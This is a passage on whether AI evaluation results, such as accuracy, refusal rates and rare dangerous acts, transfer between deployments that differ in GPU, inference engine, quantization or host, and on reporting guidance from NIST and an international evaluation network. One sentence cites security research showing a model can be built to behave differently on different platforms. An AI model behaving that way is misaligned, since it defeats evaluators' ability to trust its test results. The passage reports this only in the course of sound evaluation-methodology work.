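An experiment from October 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested whether changes to a model's harness (the prompts, token limits and answer-reading software around it) made it more accurate. The model had 1.7 billion weights and was tuned on the biology of ageing. They ran it on one type of NVIDIA GPU, the RTX 5090, then repeated the runs on another, the RTX PRO 6000. Both times they used the same requests and questions, and the same engine, vLLM, in batch-invariant mode at temperature zero.

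The generated tokens differed in about 58 per cent of calls, but no setting's accuracy on any group of questions changed by more than one percentage point. Before the first study, Xu and Chen had specified their comparisons and the rule for deciding each one. They repeated nine of these comparisons with the new outputs and reached the same verdict each time. Two of the 54 confidence intervals for the change in accuracy excluded zero, and with 95 per cent intervals, about three would do so by chance alone.

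This result is compatible with the large gaps between engines, partly because the experiments changed different things. Xu and Chen changed only the GPU, so the input tokens and the rules for choosing the next token stayed the same. The engines with the largest gaps had altered the prompt or penalised repetition. A repetition penalty systematically hurts performance in mathematics, whereas a rounding difference between GPUs is about as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one.

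The number of questions matters as well. Suppose 5 per cent of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If each direction is equally likely, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √(0.05/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. If nine in ten changes are for the worse, they don't cancel:

| Questions | Answers that change | Typical movement, no direction | Movement if nine in ten are for the worse |
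|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 10 | 1.6 points | 4 points |
| 527 | 26 | 1.0 points | 4 points |
| 3,942 | 197 | 0.4 points | 4 points |

GPQA has 198 questions, while Xu and Chen's main tests had 527, 799 and 3,942, so undirected changes could cancel out more fully in their tests. A larger test doesn't reduce the effect of a directed change, because the damage grows with the number of questions.

As with quantized copies, average scores hide changes in individual answers. Ollama and the reference library gave the DeepSeek model different final answers on 27 per cent of the GSM8K problems, but their scores differed by 16.6 points. In Masoudian and colleagues' experiment, up to 48 per cent of Llama's answers on one benchmark changed between right and wrong. In nearly all the cases of large disagreement, the share of answers that changed was larger than the change in score.

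Finally, Xu and Chen judged results against a margin. In one group of comparisons, they asked whether turning off the model's reasoning lowered its score by 5 points or more, so a one-point change could alter the answer only if the evidence was already close to that limit. With reasoning off, the tuned model scored 63.2 per cent on the main question set in the first run and 63.1 per cent in the second.

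An average over many questions, or a conclusion with a generous margin, will probably carry over from one GPU to another if nothing else changes. The evidence comes from one small model and two GPUs of the same architecture. None of the nine comparisons that Xu and Chen repeated was about refusals or dangerous acts, and they did not repeat the other ten they had planned for this model. Anyone who needed A's exact transcripts would have found most of them changed.

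### A rare failure

Suppose an evaluator gives A 3,000 tasks in which it could do something dangerous, such as delete a customer's records, and it never does. If A's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be (1 − *p*)^3,000. For *p* = 0.1 per cent this is 5 per cent, so the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that A's rate is below 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same limit.

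Suppose the evaluator also knows that A and B differ by at most 2 per cent in total variation distance on these tasks. Any event, including deletion of the records, is then at most 2 percentage points more likely on B than on A. A deletes the records in at most 0.1 per cent of tasks, so B could delete them in up to 2.1 per cent. In a million tasks, that is up to 21,000 deletions instead of at most 1,000. A failure with a rate of 0.1 per cent on A could therefore be 21 times as common on B, even though an accuracy score of 78 could change only to between 76 and 80.

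B's rate reaches 2.1 per cent only if the whole permitted difference falls on the dangerous act. Rounding errors are unlikely to do this because they don't tend to favour one kind of act. A missing system prompt or a changed filter is a more likely cause, and Gemini's rate of harmful answers differed by far more than 2 points between the two routes. Pape and colleagues also cite security research showing that someone can build a model to behave differently on different platforms. A clean record on A would then be no evidence about B.

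A tolerance on probability ratios suits rare events better. If A's failure rate is 0.1 per cent and no answer is more than 10 per cent more likely on B than on A, B's failure rate is at most 0.11 per cent. But the ratios for individual tokens multiply over a long answer. If each token can be up to 0.1 per cent more likely on B, an answer of 1,000 tokens can be up to 2.7 times as likely, so B's failure rate could reach 0.27 per cent. Some engines differ by far more than 0.1 per cent at individual tokens.

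Testing B is simpler. About 140 clean trials on B would exclude a rate of 2.1 per cent, and 1,500 would exclude 0.2 per cent. To show that B is as safe as A appears to be, the evaluator needs 3,000 clean trials on B, as many as in the original test. The result from A then doesn't reduce the number of trials needed, though it may still help the evaluator choose which tasks to try.

### Four remedies and their costs

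The most reliable remedy is to test the deployment that people will use. The result then reflects any faults in the template, the engine and the filters, and there is no need to show that the deployment is equivalent to another. Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* argues for this for quantized models. It treats compression as a change to the deployed system and calls for new tests of bias in open-ended answers as well as short-form safeguards. It also reports that prompting a model to reason before it answered, a remedy that roughly halved the effect in some model families, did nothing in others.

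The drawback is that a model served by ten hosts would need ten evaluations, and each host can change its software the next day. Pape and colleagues recommend that people who test hosted services repeat important evaluations and describe the results as dependent on the date. Few organisations could afford to keep repeating a test that needs expert graders.

A bridging test takes less work. The evaluator runs a small part of the original evaluation on B and checks whether the results agree with A's. Drug regulators use a similar approach when they ask for a small study in a new region before accepting foreign trial data. If A and B differ in correctness on only 30 of 1,000 questions, as in an earlier example, those 1,000 questions can be enough to show that their scores are within 2 points of each other, whereas the full MMLU has almost 16,000 questions.

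A bridging test covers only the property it measures. Agreement on 1,000 mathematics questions can justify reusing a mathematics score, but a refusal rate needs its own sample of harmful requests. The sample should also include conditions in which deployments tend to differ, such as long answers, tool calls and long inputs. Anthropic's usual checks missed three faults that users noticed, so a bridging test using similar questions might have missed them too.

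Operators can also keep the stack constant by using the same weights, engine version, settings, template and type of chip everywhere. This can keep even individual answers the same. Partway through their second study, Xu and Chen had to move to another machine with the same type of GPU. They repeated 900 calls for each of three models, and every token matched.

Exact matching is a powerful bridging test because nobody has to grade the answers. If 3,000 randomly chosen tasks produce identical texts on A and B, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of such tasks would produce different ones. B's rate of dangerous acts can exceed A's by no more than the share of tasks on which their texts differ. So if the evaluator is also 95 per cent confident that A's rate is below 0.1 per cent, B's is below 0.2 per cent with at least 90 per cent confidence, since both limits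 have to hold. This works only if each deployment always gives the same answer to the same request. Temperature zero alone doesn't guarantee that, because an answer can still vary with the other requests in its batch, so both deployments would also need a batch-invariant mode.

A fixed stack reduces speed and limits operators' choices. In Pape and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 30B produced 12 tokens a second with the reference library and 137 with SGLang, so requiring every operator to use the reference library would be very expensive. Operators could agree on a fast engine instead, but they would still have to buy the same chips and test again after every software update. Deployment B's operator chose different chips and 8-bit weights to save money, and would lose both savings.

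The easiest solution for the evaluator is to limit the claim to what was tested. "A scored 78 on 3 November" stays true whatever happens to B. But B's customers then have to run their own tests or take the risk. A limited claim helps them most when it includes enough detail for someone else to run a bridging test.

### What evaluators are asked to report

Two public bodies published guidance on such details in 2026. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. It is meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems.

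Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several practices in the draft that affect whether others can reuse a result. Evaluators should document their protocol settings, qualify their claims, and consider publishing the result for each question as well as the average. The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out factors that can change the results, such as the prompt format and the conditions in which a task runs.

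With A's results for individual questions, B's operator could put the same questions to B and make a paired comparison without paying to run A again. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing these results for this reason.

The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also proposed testing under varied conditions, including reworded prompts, altered data formats and interface errors. Their list doesn't include a different engine or chip, so an evaluator could follow the whole proposal and still test only one deployment.

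The other guidance is the July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It addresses deployments more directly, warning that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It asks evaluators to document the provider and any serving details they know. They should also record the model and evaluation code versions, the prompt templates, the sampling settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

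The network also recommends what amounts to a bridging test. Because a faulty engine, a wrong template or quantization can degrade a model, evaluators should check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy. But they are supposed to use the exploratory set for this, which has only about two to five questions elsewhere in the guidance. A deployment that should score 78 per cent but scores 62, as the DeepSeek model did with Ollama, would still get at least four of five questions right 37 per cent of the time. Detecting a fall of that size with 80 per cent probability takes about 50 questions, and smaller falls take many more.

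The network's guidance mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it helps little with results on refusal rates and rare acts, which carry over least well.

Pape and colleagues give a more detailed list, which depends on how much the evaluator controls:

- **Someone who runs the model** should report the engine and its version, the exact weights and their precision, the hardware, the decoding settings, the handling of the template and any relevant optimisations.
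- **A customer of a hosted service** should report the provider, the full model name, the date, every setting sent with the request and any version information the service returned.
- **A customer of a router** such as OpenRouter should also report the routing rules, the host that answered each request where this is known, and whether the router retried failed requests or used a fallback.

These details don't show which other deployments a result covers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED) for the same international network, comes closest to asking for that. It recommends that evaluators state the system's version and settings, the contexts their results are meant to inform, and where the results may not generalise.

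ISED also asks for confidence intervals. Its example is a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval from 74 to 89 per cent. That interval shows how the score might vary with another set of similar questions on the same deployment. It does not cover variation between engines, so B's true score could lie outside it even if the evaluator made no mistake.

A's evaluator could add the missing information in a few lines: "We tested the 16-bit weights with this engine, template and system prompt on 3 November. A second engine scored within 2 points on 1,000 of the questions. We have not tested quantized copies, and our refusal rate applies only to the deployment we measured." B's operator would then know to run a bridging test with the 8-bit weights before relying on the accuracy score, and to measure B's refusal rate separately.
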